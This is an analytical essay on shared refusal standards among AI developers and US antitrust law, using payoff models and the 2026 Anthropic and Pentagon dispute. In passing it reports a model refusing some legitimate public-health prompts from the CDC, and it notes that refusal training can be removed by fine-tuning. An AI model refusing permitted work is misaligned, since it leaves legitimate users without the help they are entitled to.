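# Shared refusal standards among AI developers and the limits of antitrust law

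## How developers that refuse work get undercut, and the basic law on agreements between rivals

A shared refusal standard is a common rule under which competing AI developers decline, or train their models to decline, the same defined kinds of work. It is meant to prevent undercutting, which means winning business by accepting work that a rival refuses. When a developer turns down a harmful but profitable job, a competitor may quickly take it. The harm then happens anyway, and the developer that refused has only lost the fee. If every capable developer refused, the customer would have no other developer to do the work.

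A shared refusal standard may violate antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. Courts have long condemned many agreements in which competitors promise one another not to sell something or deal with someone, and a shared refusal standard looks much like such a promise. Whether it is unlawful depends on how the developers draft it and how a court classifies it.

### What counts as a shared refusal standard

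A developer writes its own usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with its models, and can change it alone. The policy is therefore not a shared standard, even if a rival's policy forbids the same things. A prominent example of a developer refusing on its own came in February 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive declined to let the US military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, although the Department of War insisted on "any lawful use" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Anthropic did not need any other developer's agreement to take that position, and no other developer had promised to take it too.

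A law that forbids the work differs from a shared refusal standard because it binds developers that never agreed to it and the state enforces it. Refusal standards matter mainly for work that is harmful but lawful, because when the work is already a crime, the threat of prosecution does much of what a standard would do.

An agreement to slow AI development differs from a refusal standard because it limits how fast developers improve their models, whatever customers use them for. Under a refusal standard, the signatories (the developers that have joined) may build as quickly as they like and compete on price, quality and everything else, as long as they refuse the defined work. Most of the recent legal writing on safety agreements between AI developers concerns pauses and slowdowns, so its conclusions only partly apply to refusals.

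### The dossier job

Suppose a customer asks five developers to compile dossiers on a country's whole population, using records the customer can lawfully buy. Such a request is plausible. Amodei wrote that under current US law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life.

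The job pays 100 units, split equally among the developers that accept it. If any developer accepts, the public trusts AI companies less, and each of the five loses 25, including those that refused. If all five accept, each receives 20 and loses 25, ending at −5, whereas if all five refuse, each ends at 0. If only one accepts, it keeps the whole fee and ends at 75, and if only one refuses, it earns nothing and still loses 25.

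| Other developers that accept | Payoff from accepting | Payoff from refusing | Gain from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 1 | 25 | −25 | 50 |
| 2 | 8.3 | −25 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 0 | −25 | 25 |
| 4 | −5 | −25 | 20 |

Accepting is the better choice in every row. Once one developer has accepted, the others lose the 25 whatever they do, so they can only decide whether to take a share of the fee. When nobody else has accepted, the fee is largest. Five developers that each reason correctly will therefore all accept, and each will end up 5 worse off than if all had refused. The people in the dossiers presumably lose more, but the table doesn't include their losses.

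A promise to refuse makes the developers better off financially because they lose money as a group whenever anyone does the job. Together, the five collect 100 and lose 125 through reduced trust. If the loss of trust had cost each developer 15, each would have made a profit of 5 when all of them accepted the job, and a promise to refuse would have cost them money. Some harmful work is surely profitable in this way. A shared standard could still cover it, but the developers would need a motive other than profit.

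The outcome will change only if accepting becomes more expensive, for example because a developer that accepts must forfeit a deposit. The last column of the table shows how large this penalty must be. If it is above 20, the situation in which everyone accepts is no longer stable. For everyone to keep refusing, it must exceed 75, which is what a developer gains by being the only one to accept. If the others would catch that developer only half the time, the penalty must exceed 150.

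Penalties between 20 and 75 reduce the number of developers that accept the job but don't stop it. At 30, three developers accept and two refuse, because a third acceptor gains 33.3 by joining, which is more than the penalty, and a fourth would gain only 25. At 60, exactly one developer accepts, and the dossiers still get made. That developer ends with 15 and the other four end with −25 each.

Repeated dealings can partly replace the penalty, though less than one might hope. Suppose similar jobs keep arriving, and all five developers go back to accepting them for good as soon as one breaks ranks. That developer gains 75 once, then gets −5 instead of 0 on every later job. It would do better by continuing to refuse only if it expected more than fifteen further jobs and cared about them as much as about the present one. The threat is weak because each developer loses so little per job when cooperation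 collapses.

These calculations assume that only the five developers can do the work. They would no longer hold if there were leakage, meaning that an outsider or a freely downloadable model did the work the five refused.

### The collective-action argument

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, brought this kind of analysis into the discussion of AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They described a collective action problem as one where everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it does better by defecting. Their main concern was speed. Building on an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong and co-authors, they reasoned that when one company cuts back on safety testing to get ahead, its rivals do the same to catch up, and all of them finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise,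 but with riskier systems.

Askell and colleagues count refused work among the costs of acting responsibly. Their example is a company that gives up revenue by turning down a type of facial recognition work that could threaten people's civil liberties. Their model arguably fits refusals better than safety spending. They concede that real cooperation comes in degrees and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. A developer either compiles the dossiers or doesn't, although a dispute over what counts as a dossier would make compliance unclear again.

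They also stated when cooperation is rational. Take two companies, and write *a* for a company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other's cooperating. It should cooperate if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

From this they derived five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher *p*), larger gains from mutual cooperation, smaller losses for a company that cooperates alone, smaller gains for one that defects alone, and larger losses when everybody defects.

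The dossier job fits this form if one developer treats the other four as a bloc that will either refuse or accept. Then *a* = 0, *b* = −25, *c* = 75 and *d* = −5, and the inequality fails for every value of *p*, so accepting is the better choice however much the developer trusts the others to refuse. With a penalty *F* for accepting, refusal becomes rational only when *F* > 20 + 55*p*. The more confident a developer is that the others will refuse, the larger the penalty needed to keep it from accepting. A penalty between 20 and 75 makes the dossier job what game theorists call an anti-coordination game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Askell and colleagues generally advise building trust, but they make an exception for these games because trust backfires in them.

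### When customers reward refusal

On a more optimistic view, developers that refuse work recover the lost business from other customers. Economists who study product safety generally accept that markets push companies towards safe products, provided that customers know how safe a product is, prefer safety and act on that preference. Companies that disappoint these customers lose sales and reputation. On this view, customers would leave a developer that accepted the dossier job for one that refused it. Customers would in effect penalise the developer themselves, so rivals would not need an agreement.

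Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War offers evidence for both views. The refusal was expensive. The Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and labelled it a supply-chain risk (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within hours of Anthropic losing its contract, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own deal (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026), which Fortune (2026) valued at up to $200 million.

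But customers did react, and Claude rose to first place on Apple's App Store from 42nd a few weeks earlier. In the United States, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped 295% the day after OpenAI's announcement and its downloads fell 13%, according to Sensor Tower figures in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*.

The episode is an imperfect test. Computing reported in *Claude tops App Store as Pentagon deal reshapes AI rivalry* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's deal also prohibits domestic mass surveillance, so OpenAI may not have sold what Anthropic had refused to sell. The customer was also a government, which can punish a supplier in ways an ordinary buyer cannot. A surge in downloads does not necessarily bring in revenue, and Axios called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

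Even if customers reward refusal, the payoffs suggest that such rewards will more easily lead one developer to refuse than all of them. A developer facing four acceptors gives up only 20 by refusing, so a little more than 20 in extra business is enough to change its decision. Each further refusal leaves a larger share of the fee for those that still accept, and the last of them would lose 75 by refusing. The reward may also shrink as more developers refuse, since a developer that refuses hardly stands out once most of its rivals have done the same.

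Which view is right depends on the job and the buyers. Customers can discipline a developer when they can see who does the work, object strongly enough to leave, have a comparable product to move to, and together spend more than the contract is worth. An unpopular, widely reported government contract comes close to meeting these conditions if the company that takes it relies on consumer subscriptions. Undercutting succeeds when the work is secret or obscure, when the whole industry gets the blame, when one buyer is worth more to the developer than all the others combined, or when the people harmed buy nothing from the developer. Askell and colleagues expected that AI would often harm third parties and that customers would often not know what AI systems do. A classified contract to compile dossiers would meet most of the conditions for undercutting.

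Some employees at Google and OpenAI saw the problem as one of coordination. Nearly 900 signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing (Fortune, 2026; Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was using each company's "fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only while none of them knew where the others stood (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

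That reasoning is right for companies that would rather refuse as long as the others do, since knowing the others' position may be enough for them. It is wrong for companies with the payoffs in the table, because a developer that knows the other four will refuse can get the entire fee by accepting the work. Those companies need a commitment with a penalty for breaking it, which raises antitrust questions.

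### Agreements between rivals under US law

Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court long ago read the provision as covering only unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would cover a great many ordinary contracts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notes in its guide to the antitrust laws that even two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense.

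A Section 1 violation requires an agreement. Section 1 does not apply to a developer that decides on its own to turn down the dossier job, however much the customer loses. It also does not apply to developers that refuse because a statute requires them to. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that obeying a binding legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors. Of the ways to get the dossier job refused, only the shared standard is exposed to Section 1.

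An agreement between rival developers to refuse certain work is horizontal, meaning that it is between competitors. Courts treat horizontal agreements most strictly. They apply the per se rule to some of them, which makes an agreement unlawful without any inquiry into its effects or the reasons for it. According to the FTC, this rule covers plain arrangements among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids, and allows no defense or justification. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds agreements to restrict output. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), typically only horizontal restraints can be unlawful per se.

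Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason. They examine the facts, including the firms' market power and the structure of the market, and weigh how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Felstead says most US antitrust cases are judged this way. Courts can also use a shorter "quick look" analysis when the harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics.

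The classification matters a great deal to the five developers because the per se rule would bar them from defending their agreement by explaining what the dossiers would do to the population. The rule of reason would let them offer a defense, but it would have to concern competition, and it is not obvious that protecting people's privacy counts as a benefit to competition.

The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce the federal antitrust laws, but only the department can obtain criminal penalties. A violation of Section 1 is a felony, with a maximum fine of $100 million for a corporation and maximum penalties of $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust laws. Felstead points out that a federal decision to leave an agreement alone does not bind them. Private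 parties can seek damages or a court order to stop the conduct, and according to the FTC they bring most antitrust suits. They need not be large companies. Four subscribers to AI chatbots brought the September 2026 suit over an alleged pact to slow development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Developers fear private suits mostly because of the damages. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone injured in their business or property by an antitrust violation recovers three times the loss, known as treble damages, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. If the customer for the dossiers proved a violation and a loss of 100, it would recover 300, or 60 from each of the five developers if they split it evenly. Joint refusal leaves each developer only 5 better off than joint acceptance, so a one-in-twelve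 chance of such a judgment is enough to wipe out the gain, even before defense costs. This lends some support to the warning in Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that legal uncertainty can deter developers even from cooperation that would probably survive a challenge.

Courts have good reason for this suspicion. A price war is also a collective action problem: each seller gains by cutting its price, but all of them end up poorer. A promise to stop would help the sellers at their customers' expense, and antitrust law exists in large part to prevent such promises. A promise among developers to refuse the dossier job has the same structure. The terms, checks and penalties that would make developers keep it would also prove to a court that they had made an agreement, as Felstead says of a coordinated pause.

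## Choosing which work to refuse and how many developers must join

A joint promise carries legal risk, so developers have good reason to make one only where refusing separately would fail. Whether it would fail depends mostly on the kind of work. Some work is already illegal. Some is lawful but harms third parties, either directly or through the combined effect of many users. Some is contested, meaning reasonable people disagree about whether anyone should do it.

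### Three classes of work

Developers can most easily agree to refuse illegal work, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, but a joint rule adds least there because the threat of prosecution already deters them. Such a rule mainly helps against customers who hide their purpose and try one developer after another until they find the most lenient.

The law defines which work is illegal, but often by the user's intent, which a model cannot observe. A terrorist and a public health laboratory may ask the same question about a virus. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the government. Anthropic worked with the government to restore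 access. If every developer had applied the same strict rule, the agency could not have turned to another developer's model in the meantime.

A joint rule adds the most when work is lawful but harms third parties, because the developer doesn't risk prosecution, the buyer doesn't bear the harm, and a rival can openly take the job. The dossier job is an example. Amodei argued in his February statement that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

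The line is hard to draw because the harm comes from quantity. Finding one person's address is an ordinary task, while doing it for a whole population and linking the results produces dossiers. A rule therefore needs a threshold, which customers can work around. Suppose each developer refuses to profile more than 10,000 people for any one customer. A customer who wants 50,000 profiles can order 10,000 from each of five developers without any of them breaking its own rule. The developers would notice only if they counted the customer's orders together.

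Autonomous weapons are contested work. Amodei conceded that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" for national defense, but objected that current models are too unreliable to power them and that proper oversight does not exist yet. Someone could accept all of this and still think that an elected government should decide what risks its military takes. If only one developer refuses, the government can buy from another, but a refusal by every capable developer means that a handful of companies have settled a public question. This is a serious objection to joint rules for contested work, although one reply is that no company is obliged to supply weapons to anyone.

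The reasons for refusing contested work also affect how well developers can write a rule against it. A rule based on concerns about reliability could lapse once a system passed an agreed test, but no test would settle a moral objection to machines choosing whom to kill.

People can even disagree about which class a job belongs to. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use AI for it. If so, a developer loses nothing by refusing it. Amodei used the same phrase to include the analysis of lawfully purchased records, and a developer could lose a great deal by refusing that. A standard that names "mass surveillance" without listing the forbidden acts would let signatories believe they had agreed when they hadn't.

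### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, concerned both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years to provide Claude. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

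On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand. He met Amodei on February 24. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

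Other vendors did agree to do the work. OpenAI made its deal on February 27, the day of the deadline (The Intercept, 2026). xAI, now part of SpaceX, also accepted classified work for "any lawful purpose", and Google followed (Fortune, 2026). By May 1 the department had agreements with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). In September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He also said that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

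After Anthropic refused two jobs, the department withdrew all its business, and Hegseth also told military contractors to stop dealing with the company. Anthropic gave evidence in court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, so the refusal put at risk many times the value of the $200 million agreement. The government did not rebut that evidence.

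When a customer ties the refused work to its other business, a joint refusal becomes more valuable to the developers but much harder to maintain. In the dossier example, suppose each of the five developers also earns 40 from the same customer for harmless work, and the customer drops any developer that refuses when another is willing. A developer now gains 60 instead of 20 by accepting when the other four accept. If all five refuse, the customer can drop them only by going without AI, so the threat no longer works. But a developer that accepts alone could also take over the other four's harmless work, worth 160, which raises its gain from 75 to 235.

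Employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI asked for a joint refusal before the deadline. Their open letter urged the two companies' leaders to "stand together", Engadget reported, and more than 200 people had signed it by the evening of February 26, according to Axios. In March, employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) described an April letter in which hundreds of AI researchers at Google asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to turn down all classified military work. The request covered far more work than the February letter and would have bound only Google, after OpenAI and xAI had already signed deals. Google confirmed its own deal a day later.

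In 2018, employee protests led Google not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. The work continued without Google, and the software company Palantir now supplies the military's Maven system.

Anthropic's case is still in the courts. The department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and on March 9 Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. On August 27 the district court in California ruled that one designation was illegal and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its work.

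On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case.

Neither ruling protects a developer from being undercut. Even the California court, which found for Anthropic, accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes. The Washington ruling also creates a problem for standards that developers build into their models. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform national-security functions. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms, and the California court found that the company could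 not change a model once the department had deployed it. If a developer trained its models to refuse the same work, a government could more easily argue that the product itself was unreliable.

### Which refusals already coincide

A developer's public usage policy may not show what it actually refuses, because a contract can relax the policy. Anthropic's policy for military customers, for example, had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations. The terms developers offered for classified military work allow a better comparison, because the developers risked losing a large customer.

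| | Anthropic (last offer) | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Any lawful purpose |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Refuses, even where lawful | Rules out deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | Advises against it | Not public |
| Autonomous weapons | Refuses with current technology | Rules out independent control where law or policy requires a human | Advises against use without human oversight | Not public |
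| High-stakes automated decisions | No separate refusal | Rules out those that require human approval | Not public | Not public |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, cloud hosting, its own filters and staff | Government can request changes to safety settings | Not public |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all object to the same two uses, and OpenAI wrote that several other leading developers generally share its limits. The developers agree less closely than this suggests. OpenAI's original contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities, which arguably left room for dossiers compiled from lawfully purchased records. On March 2 OpenAI published an amendment that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data, which on paper would prohibit such dossiers.

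OpenAI's weapons clause is narrower than Anthropic's refusal. It forbids OpenAI's models from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said its contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limit. It also hosts its models in the cloud, which it said rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the device.

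Critics were not persuaded. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept complained that outsiders had no proof of the limits. But OpenAI has a fair point about enforcement, because it can run its own filters to check whether the department crosses its limits. Anthropic refused more but could not see how the department used Claude.

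Google's limits are weaker still. The Next Web described them as advisory and reported that the government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings. But a developer may refuse more in practice than its contracts require. The Next Web also reported that in February Google quietly left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

Any limits in xAI's contract are not public. According to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the department had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in its AI contracts. A shared standard could start from a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data, because Anthropic and OpenAI already accept such a ban in some form. It would also require turning Google's advice into a commitment and getting one from xAI.

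### When an outsider takes the job

Suppose now that all five developers refuse the dossier job, but that an outsider, a developer that has not joined the standard, takes it with probability *q*. If it does, each signatory still loses 25 in public trust, so each expects −25*q*. Had all five accepted, each would have ended at −5. Refusing together therefore pays the signatories only if

25*q* < 5, or *q* < 0.2.

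The public can gain even when the signatories don't. Let the dossiers do 400 of harm to the people in them, whoever compiles them.

| Probability *q* that an outsider does the job | Each signatory's expected payoff | Expected harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −5 | 80 |
| 0.5 | −12.5 | 200 |
| 0.8 | −20 | 320 |
| 1 | −25 | 400 |
| All five signatories accept instead | −5 | 400 |

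At *q* = 0.5, the standard halves the expected harm, but each signatory ends 7.5 worse off than if all had taken the job. Together they lose 37.5, while the public avoids 200 in expected harm. For any *q*, the public gains 400(1 − *q*) and the signatories lose 125*q* − 25, so the public's gain exceeds the signatories' loss until *q* reaches about 0.81. This comparison leaves out the job's value to the customer and the outsider. Between 0.2 and 0.81, a standard is worth having by this measure, but developers that care only about profit would not join it.

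Leakage also makes the standard harder to maintain, because a signatory has less reason to protect the industry's reputation if an outsider will probably damage it anyway. A signatory that breaks the standard still gets 75, but one that refuses the work now expects −25*q* instead of 0. The penalty needed to deter a breach therefore rises from 75 to 75 + 25*q*, or 87.5 when *q* is 0.5.

These results depend on whom the public blames. If the signatories lost only 10 each when an outsider did the job, they would be better off refusing together up to *q* = 0.5. If they lost less than 5, they would be better off refusing at any value of *q*. Publicity about who refused could reduce the loss, though people may not distinguish between AI companies when they learn that one of them has compiled a file on everybody.

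The chance that someone takes the refused job rises quickly with the number of outsiders. If each of five outsiders has an independent 10% chance of taking it, the chance that at least one does is 41%. The standard therefore needs nearly every developer whose product would satisfy the customer in question, rather than a fixed number or market share of signatories, and a small developer that can do the job matters as much as a large one.

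### How far behind the outsiders are

Existing industry groups do not include all the relevant developers. The Frontier Model Forum, through which developers share safety information, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, neither SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) nor any startup is a member. Even if all the forum's members had refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could still have turned to xAI's model, Grok.

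Foreign developers are close behind. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, but that the lead had shrunk to between 4 and 6. He blamed this partly on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. His testimony and the article that quotes it both come from people with reason to stress how small the lead is, because the forum's members want to be free to fight this threat together and the article argues for a law to let them. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in cyber capabilities. It estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

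Open-weight models are the hardest to bring under a standard. Their developer could join and train the model to refuse the defined work, but Just Security notes that users can cheaply remove such training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. The developer also cannot monitor or cut off users who run the model on their own computers. An outsider's model may even get its abilities from a signatory's model. A White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and a model's safeguards do not reliably carry over when another developer distills it.

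A lag of a few months helps only with work that needs the newest models. Suppose a customer wants two years of a harmful service that only the signatories can provide today, and a downloadable model catches up after five months. If the service would do 400 units of harm, spread evenly over the two years, refusing it prevents about 83. The delay is worth more if people can use it to protect themselves. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems, to selected partners so they could strengthen their defenses. Software they repair during those months stays repaired when a downloadable model catches up.

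The lag offers the most protection against work such as cyberattacks, which are mostly illegal already and where undercutting is a smaller problem. Compiling dossiers from purchased records is lawful, so it has more need of a joint rule, but it may not require the newest models. For a private buyer with competent engineers, *q* could be close to 1 from the first day.

A customer that can use only certain models is a better target for a standard. The US military is unlikely to give classified work to a Chinese developer, and it needs suppliers that it has cleared for its networks. Only the few developers that could get clearance and do the work would therefore need to sign. If even one of them doesn't sign, *q* might still be close to 1. Vincent reported that Michael called the Pentagon's former reliance on a single model a mistake and said its first priority was to get several.

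## Deciding whether developers have made an agreement

Suppose all five developers turn down the dossier job and the customer sues. The customer must first show that the developers agreed to refuse, because Section 1 does not cover rivals that independently make the same decision. The developers need not have signed anything. A Justice Department manual that Felstead cites describes an agreement as an understanding or "meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors. In a criminal case, the agreement itself is the offense, so prosecutors can win even if nobody acted on it.

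### How courts infer an agreement

Companies seldom put collusion in writing, so plaintiffs usually ask a court to infer an agreement from what the companies did. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court considered refusals much like those in the dossier job. The owner of a suburban Baltimore cinema asked the major film distributors for first-run films. They all refused and kept their new films for downtown cinemas. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Court let the verdict stand. Downtown cinemas drew larger audiences, so each distributor had a good reason to refuse regardless of what the others did. The Court held that parallel conduct, meaning similar behavior by rivals, does not conclusively prove an agreement, though a jury may take it into account.

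*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made it harder to bring a case alleging an agreement between competitors. Telephone and internet customers sued the large regional phone companies, which had stayed out of one another's territories. The customers quoted the chief executive of one company, Qwest, who had said that moving into a neighbor's territory might bring in a quick dollar but "that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court still dismissed the complaint, because each company might have stayed in its own territory for its own reasons. The Qwest executive had also told reporters that entering on the available terms made no business sense. Since *Twombly*, a complaint has had to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely possible. The outcome is encouraging for AI developers because it suggests that an executive can publicly call some business wrong without joining a conspiracy.

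Rivals can form an agreement with very little contact. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients. He asked them to make competing cinemas charge a minimum price for later showings of their films and stop pairing those films in double bills. The distributors largely went along, though nobody proved that they had discussed it with one another. The Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had the same request, that it risked losing business if it complied alone, and that all of them could profit if they complied together.

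Lower courts now look for "plus factors", which are facts that independent decisions would not easily explain. An important one is conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. The dossier job has this feature, because a developer gives up 20 by refusing when the other four accept, and 75 by refusing when the other four also refuse. These losses are the reason for having a shared standard, and they also help to prove that one exists, because the customer's lawyer could argue that five companies would never all give up so much without promises from one another.

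A developer accused of making an agreement can answer that refusing was in its own interest, perhaps because it feared losing subscribers or staff. Anthropic has unusually good evidence of its independence because it refused the Department of War's terms in February 2026 while its rivals accepted them.

Rivals may also coordinate tacitly, by watching one another and responding to what they see. Felstead notes that courts have declined to treat this as a Section 1 violation. If the five developers expected a long enough series of similar jobs, each might keep refusing for fear that the others would start accepting as soon as it did. That would be lawful as long as none of them sought or gave any assurance. But developers that cannot talk to one another may disagree about what counts as a dossier, and a single misunderstanding could end the refusals.

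How much a plaintiff must show also depends on the stage of the case. A complaint needs only facts that make an agreement plausible. Once the two sides have exchanged documents, the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action, a test the Supreme Court applied in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986). A developer that wins only at this later stage has already paid for years of litigation.

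### Forms of joint refusal, from least to most exposed

The table ranks five ways of refusing the same work by the risk that a court would find an agreement. It does not cover whether such an agreement would be unlawful.

| Form | What a plaintiff could use as proof | Risk | What keeps developers refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent policies that coincide | The similarity and any private contacts | Low | Each developer's own reasons |
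| Public promise conditional on rivals doing the same | The promise and any rival's reply | Low at first, much higher once a rival accepts | Fear that the others will stop refusing |
| Parallel promises to a government | A common text and a known list of signatories | Moderate | Publicity and official pressure |
| Separate contracts with one auditor or supplier | The contracts and what the auditor told each developer about the others | Moderate to high | Inspections and penalties |
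| Signed mutual agreement | The document | Near certain | Penalties that rivals can enforce |

**Independent policies.** The limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set for military customers overlap, and OpenAI has said publicly that other leading developers generally share its limits. That remark shows only that OpenAI knew what its rivals were doing, though a plaintiff could quote it. OpenAI also made its own deal with the department on the day of Anthropic's deadline, which it is unlikely to have done if it had promised to support Anthropic's refusal.

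Felstead reports that an essay from the Anthropic Institute said Anthropic expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A developer could make a similar conditional statement about refusing the dossier job.

If no rival accepts a developer's proposal, there is no agreement, and Section 1 does not punish an attempt to make one. The FTC can still act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, one of two US publishers of the coupon booklets that come with newspapers. On a call with investment analysts, Valassis's chief executive had explained how it would stop competing for its rival's customers and warned that the price war would resume if the rival did not do the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude and did not need to show that the rival had accepted.

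The FTC poses a fairly limited risk to developers. Private parties cannot sue under the *FTC Act*, so an unaccepted invitation does not expose a developer to treble damages under federal law. Most companies accused of such invitations have settled, so judges have rarely tested the theory. The best-known cases concern prices and customers, and it is unclear whether the FTC would bring one against a developer that invited its rivals to turn down harmful work.

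The case is harder when a rival responds by doing the same thing. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told analysts that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held off mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had not done so. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued in 2009, a judge let the case proceed in 2010, and the airlines did not win until 2017. An appeals court upheld the result in 2018. Delta's recent merger with Northwest, which already charged such a fee, helped their defense. A developer that answers a rival's conditional promise would likewise need reasons that predate the promise.

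**Promises to a government.** At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Although the companies signed the same text, no company's promise depended on another's. Each chose its own thresholds, so they still had to decide separately what they would refuse to build.

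A refusal standard in this form would be more exposed to an antitrust claim, because the shared text would name the work to be refused. Every signatory would know who else had received the request and who had accepted, much like the distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. The government's presence would not necessarily protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials knew about their joint buying program, and the Supreme Court held that even tacit official approval would not have made them immune.

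**A common auditor or supplier.** Suppose each developer signs a separate contract with an auditor and deposits 80 units, which it forfeits if it takes the dossier job. The deposit is enough to deter cheating if the auditor always catches it. No developer has promised its rivals anything, but the separate contracts may still amount to an agreement among them. Lawyers call that a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the auditor as the hub and the contracts as the spokes. A plaintiff must also prove the rim, which is the agreement among the developers themselves.

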